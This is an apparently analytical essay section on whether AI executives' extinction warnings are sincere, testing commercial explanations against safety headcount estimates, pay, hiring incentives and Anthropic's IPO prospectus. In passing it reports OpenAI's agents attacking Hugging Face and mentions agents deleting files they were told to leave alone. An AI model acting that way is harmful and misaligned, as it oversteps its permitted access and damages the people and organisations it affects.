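| Regulatory capture | Large ones that fear cheap or open-weight competitors | While legislators are drafting rules | Audits and licences with high fixed costs and no exemption for small firms | Policy and compliance staff, and enough testers to meet the rules |
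| Distraction | Those under most criticism for present harms | When a scandal breaks | Laws about future models, but not about deepfakes or energy use | A small, visible team on distant risks, and few people on present ones |
| Placation | Those with many worried researchers | After resignations and protests, and while recruiting | Laws that their staff want but that are unlikely to pass | Alignment and interpretability researchers, in large numbers |

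### The companies that stay silent

Defenders often argue that if talk of doom sold products, every AI company would use it, but Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek do not. Leaders of the largest technology companies have mostly been dismissive too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he said "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. If alarm about AI were good for business in general, few people would have had more reason to spread it than Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Nvidia sells most of the chips that train large models, and its value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Yet Huang told The New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, since "all it's doing is processing data".

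A critic can reply that a frightening reputation benefits only certain companies. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models they keep on their own computers, so they can present themselves as careful guardians of something powerful. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have given away the weights of many of their models, and the public might demand a ban on such releases if it came to think the models could kill everyone. Nvidia wants to sell chips to as many buyers as possible. Microsoft has had interests on both sides, since its subsidiary GitHub, which depends on freely shared software, argued against regulating open-source AI while its partner OpenAI argued that models above a certain capability should not be open.

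The reply counters the simple claim that warning of doom would help any AI company sell its products. The silent companies are roughly the ones that would lose by giving warnings, so their silence is compatible with both the hype and regulatory capture explanations. It is also compatible with executives believing their warnings, because people who feared AI founded some of these companies and not others. A better test would be whether one executive's warnings changed when his commercial interests did.

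Musk comes closest to providing it. He has warned about extinction for more than a decade, which defenders overlook when they list xAI among the silent companies. In 2014, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited him to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Musk didn't run an AI company then. He kept issuing warnings as he helped found OpenAI, left it, and launched xAI. This is fairly good evidence that he believes them, since no single commercial motive explains why he would give them in all those positions. But in March 2023 he also signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on more powerful AI systems, and he launched xAI that same year. A newcomer gains if everyone ahead of it stops, so the letter by itself is equally consistent with self-interest.

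By late 2026 the leading American AI companies had all called for slower or more limited AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on 30 November. In Spence's terms the companies had pooled, meaning they all sent the same signal, so the appeals could not show which leaders meant them.

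### Warnings before there was a product

Alexander considers the advertising, distraction and capture stories "clearly false", partly because the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a 62-page record of a discussion about the danger of superintelligence that Amodei had with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Neither man then had a model to sell, competitors to burden or AI researchers to placate, so none of the rival explanations fits these statements well.

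They show what the two men thought about a decade ago, and the men may have changed their minds since. They may also keep repeating a view they no longer hold, as Ng's remark about consistency suggests. And when Altman joked or warned in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world, he was already helping to set up OpenAI, and a grave mission can help a founder recruit idealistic researchers.

Altman's later statements were much calmer. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him in November 2023, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". In a September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI, he specified only one drawback, disruption to jobs. A month later, while Anthropic was raising money, Amodei published a long essay on how well things could go, partly in answer to his reputation as a doomer. If doom attracts investors, he had a financial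 reason to emphasize the risks at that time instead.

The executives' calm in 2023 and 2024 therefore counts against the advertising explanation, but it also makes their public statements harder to trust. Altman may have become less worried, or he may have played down a danger he still believed in because investors, lawyers and regulators were listening. If he played it down, he adjusts his public statements to his audience, and he might have done the same with his louder warnings in 2026.

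Those warnings came at a convenient time. Amodei published his September essay about two months before Anthropic's IPO. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that the company was then winning the race it wanted to slow and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* sees some legitimate concern in the executives' statements but also a motive to excite investors.

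But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Coxon resigned four days before the essay appeared. An executive would have had reason to speak up that week whether he was sincere, advertising or facing mutinous staff. The second essay, on 30 November, is a little more informative because Anthropic had sold its shares two weeks earlier, so Amodei no longer needed to raise that money. The Business Times reported that the shares rose more than 10% that day, but they were recovering from a slide the week before, and people were also speculating about mathematical breakthroughs at the leading labs.

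Timing is the biggest problem for the explanation that the warnings are meant as a distraction. Axios reported that the companies were already in "full panic" over public hostility to AI and data centres when Coxon's resignation set off calls in Congress for new AI regulation. They feared losing control of the politics altogether, with both parties rushing to slow or stop AI. An executive who wanted legislators to leave the industry alone would have been unlikely to issue another warning after that. Talk of extinction may still crowd out other complaints about AI, but it can do that without anyone planning it.

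### The laws they support

Some of Amodei's proposals fit the capture explanation, but others don't. Mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators are the kind of fixed cost that Sacks had in mind. Amodei also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and to let the government block training or releases. The waiting period would do little harm to a startup that adapts small models for hospitals, but Anthropic would lose a lot. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also opposes broad preemption, a federal law that would override state rules, which leaves Anthropic exposed to stricter state rules.

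The leading company might still like a rule that slows everyone equally. If Anthropic were three months ahead and every company had to wait 75 days, it would still be three months ahead afterwards, and would have had longer to earn money from its current model. GZERO Media adds that companies struggling to finance and build data centres would welcome a slower pace. But such a freeze would be bad for a company in second place, yet Altman endorsed a slower pace within hours. He may have believed in it, or may have wanted OpenAI to look responsible after the Hugging Face attack.

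Advertising explains the companies' record on SB 1047 more easily than regulatory capture or sincere belief does. Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Meta. An advertiser wants the public to think its product is powerful but does not want the government to restrict it. The opposition is harder to explain if the companies had been warning about extinction to obtain regulation, because they turned down an early chance to get some. It is also harder to explain if their leaders believed the warnings, because the bill was one of the first serious attempts in the United States to act on them, though people who fear a danger can still think a particular bill is a bad one.

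### What headcount could tell apart

The evidence so far counts most against the distraction explanation and the idea that all AI companies profit from alarm. Advertising and regulatory capture could still be partial motives, particularly for companies that sell access to closed models. It also wouldn't be unusual for executives to believe their own warnings. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. An executive who started out as an AI researcher could easily share these fears, although a large shareholding gives him a reason to talk himself out of them.

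Safety headcount could help distinguish sincere belief from advertising. An advertiser needs a few famous researchers and a steady supply of alarming papers, but gets nothing from a two-hundredth interpretability researcher who is unknown to journalists. A narrow count could also help distinguish belief from regulatory capture. A company that wants rules to burden its rivals needs lobbyists, lawyers and compliance officers, who appear only in the broad count. It also needs people to test models for dangerous capabilities, because the rules would require such tests, so testers are weaker evidence against capture than alignment or interpretability researchers are. A company that wanted a distraction would neglect abuse prevention and content moderation, so for this explanation alone, the staff who appear only in the broad count are better evidence than those in the narrow one.

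Headcount can't show whether executives believe their warnings or are placating worried researchers. An executive who wants to calm those researchers will give them colleagues, a team with a serious name and problems they think important. The researchers would probably notice if the company filled the team with people improving a chatbot, so the work would be real and the narrow count would be large. Insiders' accounts don't solve the problem either. An employee of one leading company told a journalist about discussing the risk with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", and said it was usually "quite a genuine concern". Such conversations are good evidence that executives aren't just performing concern for customers or Congress, but not that they aren't placating staff, because the employee is one of the people they would be trying to calm.

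A headcount can also reflect the beliefs of someone other than the chief executive. In a July 2017 podcast quoted by Alexander, Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, said its safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avert an arms race. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Brockman kept returning to the question "How do we win?" The small team was evidence of what Amodei and Christiano believed, but it was only weak evidence of Brockman's beliefs.

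Suppose, using invented numbers, that before learning anything about a company's staff, an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that its leaders are sincere, a 10% chance that they are placating employees, and a 50% chance that they have one of the other three motives. Suppose also that a sincere or placating company has an 80% chance of employing a large narrow team, and that any other company has a 40% chance. On learning that the team is large, the observer should raise the probability of sincerity to 53% and of placation to 13%, and lower that of the other three motives to 33%. Sincerity remains four times as likely as placation, however large the team is, because both kinds of company are equally likely to employ such a team. To distinguish between them, the observer would have to see how the company responds when its safety researchers ask for something that hiring cannot provide,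 such as a delay to a profitable model.

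## How many people work on safety, and what do they cost?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI do not publish how many of their employees work on safety, so outsiders have estimated the number from LinkedIn profiles, team pages and job advertisements. The two main estimates differ by a factor of more than four, and much of the gap comes from disagreement over whom to count.

### The estimate of 373

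Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at the four companies, which had more than 11,000 employees between them. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the firm to investigate after the companies declined to tell her how many safety staff they had. She published the result in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which Mint also ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

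That is about 3.4%. Olson did not give a percentage, and the true share would be slightly lower because the workforce was above 11,000. She gave a separate figure only for Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119 people, so the other three companies had 254 between them. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts OpenAI at roughly 200 and xAI at two or three, which would leave about 50 for Google DeepMind. But those two figures are not in the column, and Mentat does not say who counted them, so the Google DeepMind estimate may combine incompatible counts.

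Glass.ai searched for people whose work included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping the tools secure, or stopping them from driving users into psychosis. The search was broad enough to include people with uninformative titles, such as "member of technical staff", if they might work on safety. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who are usually outsiders that a company pays for reporting flaws.

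The result is wider than the narrow count because it covers security and users' mental health, but a search of this kind probably misses many of the lawyers, moderators and fraud investigators who belong in the broad count. It can also overcount by including bug hunters who are not full-time employees, or undercount by missing alignment researchers with empty LinkedIn profiles.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none would supply better ones. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of people working on the risks of advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function". The companies have the payroll records, so they may well be right that Glass.ai missed people. But a company with an impressive number would have had good reason to publish it in reply to an unflattering column.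 Their refusal suggests that the real figures were not much better, although companies also keep staffing secret so that competitors can't poach people.

### A stricter count

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post from September 2025, estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents work on AI safety worldwide, counting two half-time workers as one. About 600 do technical work and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. For companies, the estimate was meant to include only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, which is close to the narrow count.

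| Company | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, technical staff, September 2025 | Glass.ai's estimate for Olson, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | No separate figure |
| OpenAI | 15 | No separate figure |
| xAI | No entry | No separate figure |
| Total | 85 | 373 |

The author estimated each organization's safety headcount by making what he called an intuitive guess, after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and the organization's research. Several readers thought his guesses for the companies were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised that the data showed so few technical safety researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic. The author conceded that he could be underestimating both because they had grown quickly. His figures give the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, 50 technical staff, which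 is more than any company. That may be accurate, or a government institute's staff may be easier to find.

The author's 2022 analysis estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were doing technical safety research in 2016, while the new version estimates more than 100. One reader reasoned that if every update adds people the previous one missed, the true current numbers may be 50 to 100% higher than estimated. The three companies would then have between 130 and 170 people instead of 85. The author replied that part of the revision came from a change of method, since the old version assumed that each organization had started with one person and grown steadily, while the new one assumed that it had always been its present size. The reader's correction is therefore very rough, and even 170 is less than half of 373.

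A reader who works on technical safety at a university raised a more basic objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the author also posted *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. The analysis counts people at safety organizations, the reader objected, but some of them don't do safety work, and many safety researchers work elsewhere. The author agreed, and gave the example of someone who splits the week between testing models on ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods. He had left such people out of the count.

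The narrow count could greatly understate the safety work done at a frontier developer. If 200 engineers each spend a quarter of their time on alignment, they do as much work as 50 full-time researchers, but the narrow count includes none of them. That is a reason to take Anthropic's remark about "silos" seriously, though the remark is also convenient for the company, because nobody outside can check how its engineers divide their time.

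### One company, several figures

Anthropic is the only company with a separate figure in both estimates, so it shows most clearly how much the definition matters. Part of the increase from 40 to 119 must be real hiring. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reported that the company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026. If it grew steadily, its workforce increased by roughly 40 to 65% in the six months between the two estimates. A safety team of 40 that grew at the same rate would have reached about 55 to 65. The remaining difference of about 55 to 65 people comes from wider definitions, faster safety hiring or mistakes in one of the estimates.

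The same growth makes percentages hard to interpret. Anthropic probably had between 3,100 and 4,000 employees when Olson's column appeared, so 119 people would have been 3% to 4% of its staff. If the safety team had stayed at 119 until the end of September, its share would have dropped to 2.2%, even though it was doing as much work as before.

Nobody has published a full broad count for any of these companies. A hypothetical company of 5,000 people can show how far such a count might differ from the narrow count.

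| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and dangerous-capability testing | 100 | 2% |
| The above plus abuse prevention and content moderation | 220 | 4.4% |
| The above plus security | 370 | 7.4% |
| The above plus policy and compliance | 450 | 9% |
| The above plus engineers with a new job title | 750 | 15% |

In the last row, the company has also renamed a department "AI Safety", the kind of relabelling described earlier. The department's 300 engineers reduce factual errors and teach the chatbot to follow instructions. The company could now truthfully announce that 15% of its staff work in departments with "safety" in their names, and an outsider searching LinkedIn would struggle to prove this misleading.

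If 50 of those engineers took the title "alignment engineer", the narrow count would also appear to rise, from 100 to 150. The new title would have some basis, because an engineer who stops a coding agent from deleting files it was told to leave alone is both improving the product and working on a small version of the alignment problem. Classifying such an engineer would require knowing what the project is for and whether it would continue if it did nothing for sales.

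Reclassifying staff can also artificially lower the safety headcount. A company that moved its 100 alignment researchers into the teams that train its models, and gave them ordinary engineering titles, might appear to have no safety staff while doing as much safety work as before. A single year's headcount is therefore weak evidence without job descriptions, and a change in headcount is even weaker evidence if the company reorganized in the meantime.

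### Job postings, papers and grades

Companies that keep their staffing secret still have to advertise their jobs. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the open roles at the leading companies in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Over the previous year, the share of openings in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research accounted for 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

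Denain and Hutcheson did not separate safety research from other research. They probably classified alignment and interpretability jobs as research. If so, those jobs made up less than 12% of Anthropic's openings and less than 7% of OpenAI's, since both companies were also hiring researchers to make their models more capable. They also point out that one listing may lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. A safety team with high turnover will also advertise more jobs than one whose members stay.

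80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, lists 39 open roles in safety, policy and security at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind. The share of all openings these represent is unclear because published totals conflict. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* gives 708 for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together. But Denain and Hutcheson report that 21 chip-design roles made up 3% of OpenAI's listings, which implies about 700 at OpenAI alone. The companies may have filled or withdrawn hundreds of jobs between the two counts, or the counts may have treated jobs with several locations differently. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's listings, so someone could calculate the safety share at those two companies by reading the job descriptions.

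Published research seems easier to count, but the results can mislead. When a language model sorts the titles on each company's research pages into safety work and other work, the safety share for material up to 2025 falls at Anthropic and rises at OpenAI. But Anthropic puts many of its alignment papers on a separate website, which a count of its main research page misses. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of biology and other science, which lowers its safety share regardless of how much safety work it does on its chatbots.

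A more serious flaw is that these companies rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, but can freely publish much of their safety research. A company with five safety researchers who publish everything and 95 other researchers who publish nothing would have a safety share of 100%.

Ranking the companies by conference papers reverses their order in the strict count of safety staff, where Anthropic has the most. Of some 2,300 safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, 107 have an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and often publishes on its own website instead of at conferences.

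The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, grades the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that seven outside reviewers had judged nine companies on 37 indicators, giving Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and research, along with a survey that five of the companies completed. Axios gave no staffing figures. The grades are a poor substitute, because a company can have well-written policies and few people to carry them out. The institute could use the survey to ask every company for a headcount under the same definition, but xAI, whose safety staff are the hardest to count from outside, was among the four that did not respond.

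### What the staff cost

The best pay figure comes from the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reported that the company spent $1.711 billion on personnel in its latest quarter, when it had about 5,300 employees. That is $1.29 million per employee per year, including bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and stock. Nearly two-thirds of that was stock, which leaves about $460,000 a year in cash.

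The average covers sales staff and lawyers as well as researchers, and safety jobs vary widely in pay. Inference Jobs' *Frontier AI Jobs* lists a post on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, at $320,000 to $850,000 a year. A comparable Google DeepMind post in London pays $136,000 to $245,000. According to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), OpenAI has offered a researcher on biological and chemical risks a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, and stock would be extra.

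A round figure of $1.5 million per person, also used for the hypothetical safety team in the earlier explanation of signalling, therefore seems reasonable for Anthropic and probably too high for Google DeepMind. At that rate, the 373 people in Glass.ai's estimate would cost about $560 million a year, including $179 million for Anthropic's 119.

Anthropic spends far more on computing than on its 119 safety staff. The Indian Express (2026) reported that its computing and infrastructure expenses came to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Half a year's pay for the safety staff would be $89 million, or 1% of that. By the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on computing in three months, or about $109 million a day. At that rate, 40 hours of computing cost as much as a year's pay for the safety staff would. Much of that computing serves customers,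 so these figures don't show how Anthropic divides its spending between safety research and other research.

Both the headcount and pay estimates could be too low. Anthropic says it has materially more than 119 people working on these risks, and the quarterly figures may leave out a large part of their pay. The company had granted employees restricted stock, which they receive only if certain conditions are met. IBTimes UK reported that $23.7 billion of the cost had not yet appeared in Anthropic's accounts, and that the company expected to record it over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly over 5,300 employees, that adds $2.1 million per person per year, for a total of about $3.4 million. The table below shows how much these uncertainties matter, using an invented figure of 500 people for a much larger safety staff.

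| Anthropic's safety staff | Cost per person per year | Total per year | Half a year's cost as a share of $8.95bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $1.5m | $60m | 0.3% |
| 119 | $1.5m | $179m | 1.0% |
| 500 | $1.5m | $750m | 4.2% |
| 500 | $3.4m | $1.7bn | 9.5% |

The last row probably overstates the cost, because some of the restricted stock may already be included in the quarterly figures. It also compares the higher pay with computing bills from early in the year. As a share of the third quarter's computing bill, that pay falls to about 4%.

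Salaries are also becoming a less complete measure of what a company spends on safety. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to automate evaluations and safety audits, among other tasks. In April 2026, the value of all its internal Claude use, at customer prices, overtook its monthly personnel costs excluding stock. A safety researcher with a large allowance of Claude may now do the work of several people and cost the company much more than a salary. A count of 119 people in 2026 is therefore hard to compare with a count from 2023, and a company could greatly expand its safety work without hiring anyone.

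### Are safety staff expensive?

The argument from hiring begins with the premise that safety staff are expensive. Individually they are, at about $1.5 million a year each.

But Anthropic could easily afford to pay all 373 safety staff at the four companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that it had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public. At an assumed interest rate of 4%, that money would earn $5.2 billion a year, more than nine times the staff's estimated pay.

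The possible gain from being believed is also large. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the assumed listing price was $74 a share and that 846.8 million shares made up slightly less than 5% of the company, which implies a total value of about $1.25 trillion. Even at $1 trillion, 1% of the company is worth $10 billion, enough to pay the 119 people for 56 years. A rise in the share price makes the company's executives richer, though it does not add that money to the company's bank account. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell $250 million of shares in the offering, more than the 119 people would cost in a year.

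The company itself gains from a higher share price only on the shares it sells. If a reputation for sincerity added 1% to the price, as in the earlier example, it brought in about $800 million of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November, or more than four years' pay for the 119. Nobody knows whether the reputation raised the price at all, and some investors may have preferred a company that focused less on risk.

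Defenders can answer that the real cost is higher than the salaries, because a talented researcher who works on alignment is not building products to sell. Anthropic earned $6.6 million in revenue per employee over twelve months, according to Mint. If each of the 119 could have earned the company that much in another role, Anthropic would be giving up $785 million a year, more than four times what it pays them. This argument is stronger than pointing to salaries, and it may hold for the few people who could have led the development of a new model.

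The argument is less convincing for the team as a whole. Revenue per employee is an average, and much of the company's revenue depends on its computers, so a 5,301st employee would probably add far less. Some safety researchers would also refuse to work on making models more capable, so the company loses no product engineers by hiring them. And even $785 million is only about 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its rate for the first nine months of 2026.

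## Would a company that doubted the risk hire safety staff anyway?

The argument from hiring also assumes that a company would not pay for safety staff if its leaders thought the danger was imaginary. This assumption is plainly false for most jobs that appear only in the broad count, but it is harder to judge for jobs in the narrow count. A company that doubted the risk might still want alignment researchers and people who test models for dangerous abilities, because their work can improve the product and help the company recruit staff and avoid legal action. Several laws now also require some of that work.

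### What safety work earns

The best example of alignment research that paid for itself comes from the tiny safety team that Amodei described at OpenAI in 2017. That year he and Paul Christiano, with colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which showed how to train an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People pick the better of two attempts by the system at a task. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce attempts that this model predicts people would prefer.

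Five years later, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Human raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in a similar way. After that, a company could see the commercial value of employing such researchers even if it didn't fear extinction. That value was much less obvious in 2017, so the early work is better evidence of what its authors believed than a similar hire would be today.

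Reliability matters most to business customers, who lose money when an agent deletes their files or gives a client false advice. Two such customers supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, so the two would have brought in roughly $6.6 billion. Losing either one over an accident could cost more than several years of safety staff. Anthropic has also told investors that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and may then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". Avoiding that expense is reason enough to pay people to test models before release.

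Safety teams also attract people who work on other things. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, a news site. Even after resigning, he called the safety work there sincere, though hard to protect while competitors were moving. If having 50 safety researchers persuades ten engineers to turn down a rival's offer, a company that doubts the risk can count part of the researchers' pay as a recruitment expense.

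Lawsuits are another possible reason to hire safety staff. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organizations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The executives' own warnings may help the plaintiffs, because they suggest that the developers did know. The defendants could point to a working safety team in response. If they lose, insurance may not cover the damages. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's admission that even the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

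A company that can't insure itself has a strong financial reason to prevent accidents, but that reason is limited because its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. At its IPO price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted stock. If one of its models did $10 trillion of damage, the shareholders would bear at most 15% of it, and if a model killed everyone, nobody could sue. The financial motive for safety work is therefore strongest for accidents the company would survive, and it ends at about the scale of the disasters that executives warn of.

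### A model of self-interested spending

Economists can estimate how much safety work to expect from a company that cares only about profit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, does this for one AI developer that sells access to a model to several competing firms. The example is a group of travel agencies that put the model behind their customer-service chatbots. The chatbot saves an agency money, but sometimes it does something costly, such as giving a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Events unfold in this order:

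1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each agency over the price of access.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to do, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

Accidents directly hurt only the agencies. More safety data makes accidents rarer, though each extra batch helps less than the one before. The developer still invests in this data because the agencies will pay more for a safer model.

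It does not invest as much as would suit the industry as a whole. Suppose the developer charges a flat subscription and the agencies still do some safety training of their own. The amount of safety data that maximizes the developer's profit is then

*n* = (*m* × *φ* × *ρ* × *λ* / *λₚ*)^(1/(1 − *ρ*))

where *m* is the number of agencies, *φ* is the developer's bargaining power (its share of the gains from a deal), *ρ* measures how well the developer's general-purpose data carries over to an agency's particular business, and *λ* and *λₚ* are what a unit of data costs an agency and the developer. The amount that would maximize the profit of everyone together follows from the same formula without *φ*.

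In an invented example with 20 agencies, equal data costs, and *φ* and *ρ* both at one half, the developer buys (20 × ½ × ½)² = 25 units, but the industry would do best if it bought 100. The other 75 units would save each agency from buying five of its own, or 100 units altogether. The developer could recover only half of that saving through higher fees, so it would spend 75 to get back 50.

Under the same formula, safety spending can grow even if nobody's beliefs change. With 40 agencies instead of 20, the developer buys 100 units instead of 25, provided the agencies still do some training themselves. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of the same period a year earlier. The model would therefore predict some growth in its safety staff over that period, including part of the rise between the estimates of 40 and 119, even if complete sceptics ran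 the company.

Tsoy's model assumes one developer with no rivals, identical customers, and a product that improves their business without radically changing it. More importantly, it deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers toxic answers, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, which more training data can reduce and which customers will pay to have reduced. The model therefore supplies a baseline in which profit alone explains a company's spending on those problems. Spending on the possibility that a future AI model deceives its makers needs a further explanation.

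### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic has described its safety work to investors in its S-1, the registration statement, including a prospectus, that an American company must file before selling shares to the public. The law penalizes false statements in an S-1. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results. Its shares began trading on 19 November.

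Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety as part of what investors are buying. Its cover describes the company's unusual governance as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". The founders' letter says they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The risk section treats a safety failure as a threat to revenue even if someone else is to blame. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that an incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" on all of them. An investor unconcerned about extinction could conclude from this that the safety staff protect the share price.

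The same document also lists the company's safety views as a business risk. They could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Anthropic says influential politicians have already criticized it for its positions, and it might face investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. It still expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out about AI policy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* adds that the company fears immigration measures against its staff, although the filing does not show that any have begun.

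Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing them would hardly matter, but other government actions could hurt the company far more. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that in June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models worldwide, and that the company switched both off for every customer to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions. It is unclear whether it was punishing Anthropic for its opinions, but a hostile government could impose similar restrictions for that reason.

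This political backlash gives executives a reason not to feign warnings, which supports the case for sincerity. It gives much weaker support to the argument from hiring, because politicians object to what Amodei says and which laws he supports, and officials are unlikely to punish Anthropic for employing another interpretability researcher. A company that doubted the risk but feared retaliation could have its chief executive stop giving interviews and still keep its safety team, with all the commercial benefits.

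### Why a prospectus is costlier than an interview

The Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue if the registration statement contains an important false statement or omits something it needed to say. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors, the executives who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares may also have to pay, unless they can show they checked it carefully. An investor who sues over an interview, however, generally has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Anthropic also had no public shareholders to bring such a suit until November 2026.

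In *Omnicare* (2015), the United States Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, though an opinion the company does not actually hold can be.

The State of AI concludes that the prospectus changed the status of Anthropic's warnings. It argues that talking about extinction had for years carried little risk for Anthropic and had set the company apart from its competitors, whereas a risk factor is "a legal representation about what management believes could go wrong". This is partly right, but nearly all the legal danger lies in saying too little. Buyers have a case if Anthropic leaves out a risk and the shares collapse, but they have no losses to claim if it exaggerates a risk and nothing happens.

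Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have wanted the prospectus to mention extinction whatever Amodei privately thinks. He had spent years telling the public that AI could go catastrophically wrong, and a future plaintiff could easily have quoted him if the prospectus had omitted the subject. The warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is close to a pooling signal, one that believers and pretenders would both send once their chief executive had said as much on television. The length of the risk section doesn't prove much either. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%, against 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing from SpaceX, which also develops AI. But Anthropic's business faces more lawsuits over unsettled law, and careful lawyers tend to list such risks at length.

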